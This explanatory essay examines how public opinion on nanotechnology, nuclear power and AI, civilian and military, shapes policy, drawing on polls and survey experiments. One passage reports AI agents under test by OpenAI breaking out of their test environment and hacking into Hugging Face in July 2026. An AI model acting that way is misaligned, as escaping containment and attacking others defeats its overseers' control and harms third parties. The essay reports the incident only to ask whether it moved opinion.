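# How public opinion shapes policy on dual-use technologies such as nanotechnology and AI

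## Dual-use technologies, public opinion and the questions at issue

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear fission powers both electricity plants and atomic bombs. Nanotechnology, the making and use of materials and devices at scales of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, may help doctors find tumours early and give soldiers lighter armour. Artificial intelligence (AI) recommends films and drafts letters, and armed forces use it to pick targets. Governments have to write rules for such technologies, often before most citizens know much about them. Researchers have long asked how public opinion affects those rules, and they have a longer record to study for nuclear technology than for nanotechnology or AI.

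### Why the two uses are hard to regulate apart

Much of the term's practical use is in export law. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821, which EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises, covers any item, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Exporters need authorisation for listed items, which range from nuclear materials and lasers to computers and navigation equipment. They also need it for unlisted items if the buyer intends them for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A list alone would not be enough, because harmless items can be put to dangerous uses. *Definition of dual-use items*, a page on the Luxembourg government's website Guichet.lu, gives examples that include a computer of a certain capacity, which can go into ordinary equipment or a missile, and a naturally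 occurring virus such as Ebola.

Nearly every technology meets this definition to some degree, so the label alone is of little use to a regulator. Scholars of arms control also consider how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, so an outsider has to inspect them closely to know their purpose. But enrichment plants are few and do little else, so a state that admits inspectors to one reveals little about the rest of its industry or army. AI is both hard to tell apart by use and widespread. The same chips, and often the same model, can serve a hospital and an air force, and an inspector with enough access to distinguish the two uses would also see much of what else the computers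 do.

AI is also harder to contain. *The dilemma of dual-use AI*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, points out that software can be leaked or stolen over the Internet. It adds that civilian developers know their products might have military uses but do not design for them, which leaves arms control experts guessing at what to guard against. The American research organisation RAND also makes the difference between governing physical and non-physical assets a main theme of its comparison of AI with older technologies. Officials can weigh uranium but not a program, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

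A rule aimed at either the military or the civilian use of a technology usually affects the other, so a voter who dislikes military AI may have to accept limits on products she enjoys. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) applies the term "military AI" to logistics, intelligence, cyber warfare and targeting, as well as to weapons that fire without a human decision. The paper also mentions the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, an AI company, over the limits the company wanted to place on military use of its systems. When a pollster asks whether people support "AI", some respondents may think of a chatbot and others of a drone.

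### What people hoped and feared of nanotechnology

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. At 100 nanometres or less, familiar substances can change their colour, strength or chemical behaviour, and around 2000 engineers had high hopes for building at this scale. In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, US President Clinton (2000) proposed a national nanotechnology initiative worth $500 million. He asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel and a fraction of its weight, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and a test that could detect tumours only a few cells in size. He warned that some of these goals would take 20 years or more.

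His examples were peaceful, but the budget was dual-use from the start. The White House (2000) proposed to raise the Department of Defense's nanotechnology funding from $70 million to $110 million, more than a fifth of the total and second only to the share of the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research. Sandia National Laboratories, whose main business is nuclear weapons, put the overall rise in federal funding at 84 percent in a press release on the same day, *Sandia joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution*.

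The best-known fear about nanotechnology was "grey goo", a scenario in which a tiny machine that assembles things atom by atom also builds copies of itself. Each copy makes more copies from whatever matter is nearby, until the raw material runs out. If every machine makes one copy per round, a single machine becomes more than a trillion trillion after 80 rounds. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the scenario in *Wired*, and Michael Crichton built his novel *Prey* on it. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) attributed much of the alarm that followed to the novel. In Britain, a pronouncement by the Prince of Wales led to headlines about grey goo. A year later, as Physics World recounted, he linked nanotechnology to the possibility of a disaster like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960.

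Most specialists did not expect grey goo. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* called it "probably wide of the mark" but remained hopeful that more radical kinds of nanotechnology would bring great benefits. Specialists disagreed about whether machines of this type could exist at all. In a published exchange in 2003, Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, argued that they could, while Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that the chemistry would not allow it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, believe that the exchange entrenched an oversimplified caricature of the field.

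Other worries at the time were less dramatic but better founded. Nobody knew what nanoparticles would do in lungs or rivers, and campaign groups such as the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth objected to assurances that the technology was safe. Scientists also feared that the public would reject nanotechnology, as people in the United Kingdom and elsewhere had rejected genetically modified food.

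This mixture is why writers on AI so often compare it to nanotechnology. *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, a 2023 article in The Conversation by Andrew Maynard and a colleague, lists the parallels: large promises and heavy investment, fears for jobs, and a speculative threat to all life alongside tangible problems of health, ethics and regulation. Maynard also thinks the nanotechnology field dealt well with the public by bringing outsiders into the discussion early. He co-chaired the US government's working group on the environmental and health effects of nanotechnology, so he is partly judging his own work.

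According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear models dominate research on how to govern AI, above all in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. RAND's comparison covered nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is a useful comparison for how people form a view of something they have barely heard of. Even there the likeness is limited, because nanotechnology reached people, if at all, as an invisible ingredient in a product, whereas millions now talk to AI systems every day. An analogy does not have to rest on similarity, though. The central finding of *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* is that researchers also use the nuclear comparison for other purposes, including warnings about what will not work for AI.

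### Four things a poll may measure

An attitude is a judgement for or against something, such as the view that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Knowledge is what a person understands about the subject. Polls seldom test it and usually ask how much people have heard, which is a rough substitute. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. A policy preference is a view about what the government should do.

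People can have an opinion about a technology they know little about. *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, a March 2007 press release from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, summarises an online survey of 1,800 Americans by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues. Over 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet more than 90 percent had an opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, even when the researchers gave them no further information. Gut feeling shaped those perceptions more than any other factor. So a finding such as "most Americans expect nanotechnology to do more good than harm" can accurately report the answers and still describe a view that hardly existed before the survey.

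The gap between attitude and salience, or how much an issue matters to people relative to others, matters more for politics. A voter may tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal and then vote on the price of food. Her worry is sincere, but a legislator can ignore it without losing her vote. If she later loses her job to AI, her opinion of it may stay the same while its salience rises sharply, giving the legislator a reason to care. Pollsters cannot detect this change by asking how worried people are. They have to measure AI's importance against that of other issues, for instance by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country.

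People's attitudes toward a technology also do not determine their policy preferences, and those who worry about it may not want less of it. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found that they were somewhat more supportive. They suggest that some people see military AI as both dangerous and strategically necessary.

### Three questions

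The oldest question is whether opinion changes policy. Political scientists use the term *responsiveness* for the degree to which policy moves in the same direction as opinion. Agreement between the two is weak evidence of responsiveness, because leaders may have persuaded the public first, the same accident or war may have moved both, or they may agree by luck. The public can also influence policy without demanding anything, by leaving officials free to act within some limit. Jungherr and colleagues borrow the phrase "permissive consensus" for this. Such a public may rule out a law even if it never causes one.

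Another worry is that concern is limited and that risks compete for it. In the case of AI, the competing risks are existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, and immediate harms, such as biased decisions, job losses and misinformation. Under the *distraction hypothesis*, talk of existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms. The nanotechnology debate was similarly divided between grey goo and nanoparticles in the lungs. Stix and Maas find a "fuzzy split" along these lines among researchers on AI policy, and they warn that if the two groups compete for public attention as if it were fixed, policymakers may come to see both as interest groups and discount them. They also suggest that the concerns need not compete, because present problems such as surveillance and automated weapons may grow into the larger ones as the technology improves.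 Any competition could take place among experts, in the newspapers or in the minds of citizens, and evidence of it in one of these places does not establish it in the others.

The last question is whether anyone can improve public opinion. The word "improve" causes much confusion, because governments, companies and campaigners can mean two quite different things when they speak of moving opinion in a positive direction.

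A positive change in public opinion can mean two things. It can mean that people become more favourable to a technology or to a policy. These need to be distinguished, because a campaign that makes people like AI less may make them like AI regulation more. It can also mean that opinion becomes better informed, more stable and less divided by group. This second meaning concerns how people hold their views, so opinion could improve in this sense while turning firmly against the technology.

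Kahan's study shows why the distinction matters. His team gave some participants information about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology and compared their views with those of participants who received none. Participants with individualistic values, who tend to dismiss claims that industry is dangerous, focused on the benefits, while those with egalitarian and communitarian values focused on the risks. The information left people further apart. The parts of the second standard can therefore conflict, and a person who cares about it may have to choose between a better-informed public and a less divided one. Less division is not good in itself, since a nation can agree on a falsehood. A company that cared only about favourable opinion might have looked at the average, where gains on one side can cancel losses on the other, and concluded that the information had no effect.

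### What each kind of evidence can establish

A survey of a representative sample can show how a population answers a given question at a given time, and how the answers differ between groups or countries. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. They found that people who see AI as beneficial are more supportive of its military use. The survey cannot show that seeing AI as beneficial causes this support, because something else, such as a general liking for new technology, might cause both.

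Statistical studies of responsiveness compare polls with what governments did next, across many issues or many years. They can show whether policy tends to follow public opinion overall, and whether it follows some people's opinions more than others'. They are much less useful for studying a single technology, which may lead to only a handful of laws, and they cannot easily rule out that politicians shaped public opinion rather than responding to it.

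The best evidence of how officials reached a decision about one technology is often the history of that decision, including who pressed whom, what officials knew of public feeling, and what reasons they gave one another. But there are few such cases, and authors choose which to use. Stix and Maas use nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence to argue that experts who stand together have more influence on policy. All three cases fit the argument, but they illustrate it more than they test it, because there are only three and they appear in a paper that calls for cooperation. Stix and Maas write only that the nanotechnology community "arguably suffered" from its divisions.

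Experiments provide the strongest evidence about causes. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different information or wording, so they can attribute differences in the answers to what they changed. In one type, the conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, such as two weapons that differ in accuracy, cost and degree of human control. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters to respondents. This control over what respondents see tends to make the experiments less realistic. A respondent reads one paragraph alone, without hearing a counterargument, and is usually asked for an opinion within minutes. Researchers learn whether a change in opinion lasts only if they survey the respondents again weeks later.

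In deliberative forums, by contrast, ordinary citizens spend hours or days studying balanced information, questioning experts and discussing the issue before giving their views. Organisers can then report what participants think and, if they also polled them at the start, how much their views changed. But only a few dozen or a few hundred people take part. Their conclusions are evidence of what the public might think if it had similar time and information, and are likely to mislead an official who uses them to predict how voters will react next month.

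## What surveys show about attitudes to nanotechnology and AI

### Nanotechnology, 2004 to 2009

In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published the first nationally representative telephone survey of American views on nanotechnology, *Public Perceptions about Nanotechnology*. Their 1,536 respondents knew very little about the subject, but more of them expected benefits than risks, and more felt hopeful than worried. The benefit they most wanted was better detection and treatment of disease, and the harm they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Respondents had little trust in business leaders to protect their health from the technology's risks.

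Awareness of nanotechnology was still low in 2008, when a poll by Peter D. Hart Research Associates for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies found that nearly half of American adults said they had heard nothing at all about it. *Anticipating the Perceived Risk of Nanotechnologies* (Satterfield et al., 2009) pooled the existing surveys and found that people who saw more benefit than risk outnumbered those who saw more risk by three to one, but about 44 percent were unsure. Kahan's team, by contrast, had obtained an opinion from nearly everyone it asked, probably because the questionnaires differed in how easy they made it to say "I don't know". Cobb and Macoubrie thought the hopeful answers came from a general liking for science, which is plausible, since a person who has never heard of a technology has little else to judge it by.

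### American opinion on AI in 2026

Americans know AI much better than nanotechnology. In the summer of 2026, 76 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and about four in five had used it in the past month. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, one of 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and one of 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Most respondents took part in both, so the centre could see whether individuals had changed their minds.

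Annenberg asked what AI's impact on the United States would be "over the next 10 years". In the spring, 42 percent expected a negative impact and 17 percent a positive one. In the summer the figures were 39 and 18 percent, a change well within sampling error. About a third in each wave expected an equally good and bad impact. People were hopeful about medical research, where 57 percent expected AI to help, and most pessimistic about privacy, where only 6 percent did.

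Opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent, while people's general view of AI stayed about the same. Allowing for sampling error, the true rise in opposition was probably between 7 and 17 points.

The autumn polls are more pessimistic. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed adults on September 24–28 and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Another 27 percent thought the pace "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

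ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on October 9–13. Fifty-seven percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, according to ABC's story in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Respondents viewed its effect on them personally more favorably, with 50 percent calling it good and 49 percent bad.

Americans' concern about AI has been growing for years. Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up 13 points since 2021, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

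### Jobs, hacking and extinction

The October ABC poll is the best for comparing fears because it asked the same public about several of them in the same format. Seventy-three percent saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent of it causing human extinction. Extinction ranked last among the risks in ABC's story, but a third of adults is still a large share. Only about as many, 34 percent, saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

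Other polls seem to show much more fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on October 5, in which 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind's future. The difference is mostly due to wording, since many people who think extinction is possible would not call the risk high. Quinnipiac's 73 percent also combines 38 percent who were "very concerned" with 35 percent who were "somewhat concerned". The 38 percent is close to ABC's 33 percent, so a third or a little more is a fair estimate of the share who take the danger very seriously.

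In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16–18, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found more concern about people misusing AI.

Job fears also depend on whose job the question is about. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 41 percent of employed people were at least somewhat worried in the spring, but that question was broader, covering reduced hours as well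 as job loss.

### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between March 21 and April 4, 2025. In the survey, 59 percent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier, but 52 percent said these products made them nervous, a share that was also rising. Optimism was highest in Southeast Asia and lower in Europe and North America.

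Trust in government follows a similar pattern. In Singapore, 81 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54 percent and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest of the 30 countries. But Pew also asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, and 44 percent did. Two reputable surveys of the same country differed by 13 points, so small differences between countries may not mean much. The data also predate 2026.

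### Whether the July 2026 incidents moved opinion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were likely responsible. Researchers had long warned about this sort of event, and one might expect it to have frightened people.

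Annenberg's two waves can't serve as a before-and-after comparison for the hack because of when the interviews took place. The centre had finished 652 of the 1,320 summer interviews by June 28 and did the rest between July 7 and July 19. Only people who answered in the last four days could have heard of the hack, and none of them could have known of OpenAI's finding. The summer wave is therefore a baseline, and the hack had almost nothing to do with the jump in opposition to data centres, though many people would surely have linked the two if Annenberg had run the survey a month later.

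In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from its March 30 poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters feared for humankind's future, roughly the same as in August 2025. On regulation, 68 percent told Annenberg in the summer that the government had done too little, and two-thirds told ABC's pollsters in October that it was not doing enough. In both polls, 22 percent thought it was doing about the right amount.

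The incidents probably did not cause a large shift in general opinion. Industry leaders also issued public warnings between the two Quinnipiac polls, which should have raised concern. The figures stayed flat, which is evidence against a large effect from the warnings too. A small shift is harder to rule out, since even Annenberg's comparison of some 1,300 people in each wave cannot reliably detect a change of less than about five points. Narrower beliefs may also have moved. In October, 73 percent saw a high risk of hacking, but that figure cannot show a rise without an earlier reading of the same question. Perhaps many people already believed that AI could escape control, and the news only confirmed it. A third Annenberg wave with the same panel would be the best test of whether opinion shifted.

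### How polls on unfamiliar technologies mislead

If people invent survey answers on the spot, their answers to the same question months apart should bear little relation to each other. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between people's spring and summer answers about AI's impact, where 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second and 1 that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. If nobody's real view changed in those four months, about 64 percent of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people and the rest is noise. That is respectable, but the calculation covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took part twice, presumably because the others were unsure at least once, and people who are unsure are the most likely to have no real view.

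People are less sure about the details of policy. Only 1 percent of Annenberg's spring sample were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too much or too little, but 33 percent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. More than a third of respondents in a 50-state survey reported by the AI Index could not say whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Fox's respondents split almost evenly on whether the tech industry, state governments or Congress would best oversee AI. If a poll leaves out "not sure" on such questions, many of the answers will be guesses.

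Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to a statement regardless of its content. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and that 84 and 82 percent agreed with two other statements about control. This agreement may be real, but all three statements were worded in the same direction, so people who tend to say yes would have raised every total. The usual remedy is to give half the sample the opposite statement. The Ipsos questions for 30 countries also ask for agreement, and if people in some countries agree more readily than in others, part of the gap between, say, Indonesia and France reflects that habit rather than a difference in opinion.

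Whether a question offers a middle option matters at least as much. ABC's respondents had to choose between good and bad, and 57 percent chose bad. Annenberg also offered "equal", and 39 percent chose the negative side. The questions differ in other ways too, but the third of Annenberg's sample who chose "equal" would have had to answer differently in ABC's poll. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten opposed a local AI data centre. Annenberg found 49 percent opposed before Gallup published its poll in May and 61 percent afterwards. Gallup's figure is probably higher because Annenberg let people answer "neither", as a quarter did in the summer, and not because opposition rose sharply and then fell.

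The results of online surveys depend partly on who answers. Ipsos and Annenberg use probability panels, whose members are invited at random. In opt-in panels, people sign themselves up, often for small rewards, and weighting by age or education cannot fully correct for this self-selection. The AI Index notes a related problem in a 47-country survey of workers, whose online sample in Nigeria was disproportionately urban and educated. Changing survey methods can also create false trends, even when the new panel is good. Ipsos (2026) warns that differences from the older telephone polls by ABC and the *Post* may come from the change to an online questionnaire.

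Young adults are the most negative about AI in the Annenberg, AP-NORC and ABC polls. The AI Policy Institute's poll found the opposite pattern, with 41 percent of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. That poll asked a different question and sampled likely voters, and young people who vote may differ from those who do not. Still, a reversal this large is a reason not to rely on its age breakdown without support from other evidence.

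Survey sponsors with a stake in the result can usually influence it without falsifying anything, by choosing which answers to offer. The AI Index includes a survey by Ipsos and Google that asked whether it was more important to foster advances in science and medicine through AI innovation or to protect affected industries through regulation. Fifty-eight percent chose innovation and 41 percent chose regulation. More people might have chosen regulation if the question had mentioned protecting patients or children.

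### Regulation, asked two ways

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for rules on advanced AI, so its interests are opposed to Google's. On June 10–11, 2026, it polled 1,007 likely voters and found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. Annenberg, which does not campaign for such rules, began its summer survey wave five days later and asked whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount to regulate" AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, 22 percent about right, and 8 percent too much.

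The group hostile to regulation is the same size in both polls, but only Annenberg let people say that things were about right. If the samples were identical, about ten of the 22 points that answer received would have gone to mandatory standards in the institute's poll, and most of the rest to people who chose neither option. This is a rough estimate, because one poll sampled likely voters and the other all adults. Annenberg also asked people to judge the government's record, while the institute asked what they would prefer in future. A person who thinks current policy is about right could still prefer standards to nothing.

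The descriptions also favoured standards. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the other left all responsibility with users. The institute says it included the counterargument in its central items, but few people hold the position it set against standards. The 78 percent result is good evidence that hardly anyone wants no rules at all. Annenberg's two-thirds is a better estimate of the share who want more regulation than there is now, and the ABC poll supports it.

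The institute's own results show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but only 21 percent chose a ban when the other option was mandatory standards. These answers can be consistent, since someone who ranks standards first, a ban second and no rules last will choose the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second. Support for a ban therefore has no single true figure, and a campaigner can truthfully quote either one. The institute itself published a similar contrast, in which support for banning a local data centre fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards.

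### How much AI matters to voters

None of these figures measures how important people consider these technologies compared with other issues. When Gallup asked Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem in August 2026, their main concerns were the economy and the government itself, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026), which does not mention AI.

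Election polls show the same pattern. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran as voters' top priorities. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, the poll covered 1,057 registered voters on October 1–19. Half called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare. Even climate change, which ranked last of the 11 issues, was extremely important to 29 percent.

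A survey by Chapman University in California seems to contradict this. In April 2026 it asked 1,221 adults about many different fears, including AI for the first time. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. Harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh, at 49.7 percent. But people rated each fear separately, so they didn't have to choose between AI and other concerns.

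Even voters who consider AI the most important issue might not know which party to choose. In the October Ipsos poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest figure for any of the 13 issues, compared with 29 percent for the economy.

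## How people judge civilian and military uses of the same technology

A person who likes AI at work may dislike it in a missile, or may feel the same about both. Governments need to know which is more common. If opinions of civilian uses carry over to military ones, an accident at a nuclear power station could turn people against a nuclear arsenal, and a helpful chatbot could make voters less worried about armed drones.

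### Nuclear power and the bomb

Scholars had long suspected that Americans' doubts about nuclear power stem partly from nuclear weapons, but most research compared nuclear power with other energy sources on cost and environmental harm. Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, tested the suspicion with two survey experiments. The first, on a nationally representative sample of 904 Americans, confirmed that attitudes toward the two technologies are related. They could be related even if neither attitude influences the other, for instance if people who fear radiation dislike both technologies. The second experiment, on 1,003 Americans, was a better test of influence because it gave people persuasive information about each technology and found that this affected their opinion of the other.

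Attitudes toward nuclear weapons and nuclear energy therefore influence each other, though Baron and Herzog add that attitudes toward weapons may even drive attitudes toward energy. They describe the second experiment as exploratory, so the claim about direction needs to be replicated with a new sample. Their experiment also does not show how much of the public's scepticism about nuclear power comes from the bomb, because it measures the effect of a message read during a survey, while the scepticism has lasted for decades.

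A person can connect nuclear energy with nuclear weapons without being mistaken about how reactors work, because the same enrichment plant can supply fuel for reactors and material for bombs. *Nuclear Cognition*, a Breakthrough Institute report on how to communicate about nuclear energy, counts the confusion of the two among the public's misunderstandings. Some people probably do think a reactor can explode like a bomb. A fact sheet might reassure them, but it would do little for someone who knows that a reactor can't and connects the two because of enrichment.

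The public knew about the bombing of Hiroshima before anyone had electricity from a nuclear reactor. With AI, most people encountered civilian uses first. Millions use chatbots, and very few have seen a targeting system. If people judge the unfamiliar use by the familiar one, their opinions of civilian AI should influence their opinions of military AI more than the reverse.

### Six military uses of AI

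Jungherr and colleagues designed their January 2026 survey around this idea. Its respondents came in equal numbers from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers assumed that people who know little about military AI would judge it by something they know better, and compared three things people might use for this.

People's support for military AI might depend on their attitudes toward AI in general, autonomous weapons, or military force. If they see military AI as simply more AI, those who expect AI to benefit society would support it, and those who think AI is risky would oppose it. If they associate it with "killer robots", a moral objection to machines that decide who lives or dies would turn them against military AI in general, including uses that don't kill anyone. If they see it as military power, hawks, who accept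 force as a normal tool of foreign policy, would support it, and doves would not. More than one of these explanations could be true, so one study measured all three attitudes and estimated how well each predicted support when the others were held constant.

To measure support, the researchers asked people to rate how appropriate six uses were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses differ in whether they involve killing and in how much the machine does by itself.

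| | AI supports a decision | A human stays involved | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies potential targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

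In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Support also fell as the machine did more by itself, most steeply where it could kill without a human. Letting a machine do so was the least popular use everywhere, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The scenario describes a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to count for more against an offensive one. There is also only one example of each combination of lethality and autonomy, so some of the differences may come from the examples, such as evacuation routes, which sound humane whether a person or a machine recommends them.

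Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. With the other measured factors held equal, people who scored one point higher on the benefits scale scored 0.45 points higher on support, while a one-point difference on the hawk-dove scale predicted a 0.17-point difference. Moral objection to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support across the six uses combined, but people with the objection were clearly less supportive of the weapon that kills by itself. Even for that weapon, belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor as moral objection when the measures were standardised for comparison.

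Differences between countries made up only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI, and differences in their citizens' attitudes accounted for roughly half of that. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, support was higher among people who distrusted Russia more, and in Britain and the United States it was higher among people who trusted the United States more. Trust in China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries.

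### What the link with civilian AI does and does not show

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people's experience with "smart toasters" may turn out to matter more than their fears of killer robots, but their evidence is weaker than this phrase implies. Their benefits scale measured whether people expected AI to expand the economy, help governments plan and manage crises, help parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with existential threats. It included no questions about AI that people use at home, such as toasters or chatbots. Someone who expects AI to help governments handle crises better is already close to approving of an army that uses it. Part of the link between perceived benefits and support for military AI may therefore reflect two opinions about government use of AI. Asking people how often they use AI and how well it works for them would test the claim about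 everyday experience more directly.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. A Finn who has watched drones help Ukraine may have concluded from this that AI is useful, in which case the military opinion shaped the civilian one. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot settle this. Baron and Herzog's second experiment is a better model. Researchers could copy it for AI by giving randomly chosen participants information about AI in medicine and then asking all participants about drones. A single survey also cannot show that the two opinions will change together, so it would be rash to predict from one that support for military AI will fall because Americans have become more pessimistic about AI in general.

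Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and concluded that attitudes to AI depend heavily on where it is used. People tend to be more supportive where they see AI as helping human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where they see it as replacing judgement or threatening their rights, as in surveillance.

People can like military AI less than civilian AI and still have one general attitude that covers both. Suppose Anna gives AI in hospitals 7 out of 7 and AI in the army 5, while Ben gives them 4 and 2. Both like the military use less, as Biały and colleagues describe, but Anna is more favourable than Ben to both uses, as Jungherr and colleagues found. A government that wants to know whether the public will accept a particular weapon should look at the level of support for that weapon, because a correlation with opinion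 of civilian AI will only help it guess who will object.

### Why worried people support military AI

Jungherr and colleagues had not expected to find that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Each additional point on the risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support. The scale covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

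One explanation they offer is a *security dilemma*, in which each state arms because it fears that others will, and so gives the others a reason to arm. A person who thinks AI is dangerous may conclude that her country cannot risk leaving it to its enemies. Another explanation is that a high risk score partly measures how important people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to change everything may therefore see both great danger and great promise in it, and want the army to have it.

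A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question is. They would score high on both risk and support, even if worry had nothing to do with their view of the army. This would help explain why people with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive of military AI, another result that went against the researchers' prediction. It could even explain why people with moral objections to autonomous weapons were very slightly more favourable to the non-lethal uses. A questionnaire that reversed half of the statements would show how much this habit matters.

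If the security dilemma is the cause, warnings about the dangers of AI could increase support for military AI, which many of the people giving them would not want. If the cause is a habit of choosing high numbers, warnings might have no such effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right. The safest conclusion is that worry about AI does not reliably turn people against its military use.

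### Safety and innovation at work, in policing and in war

People who want an army to have AI may still want strict rules for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study which rules people prefer. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Before each topic, respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks.

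Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44 percent of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points.

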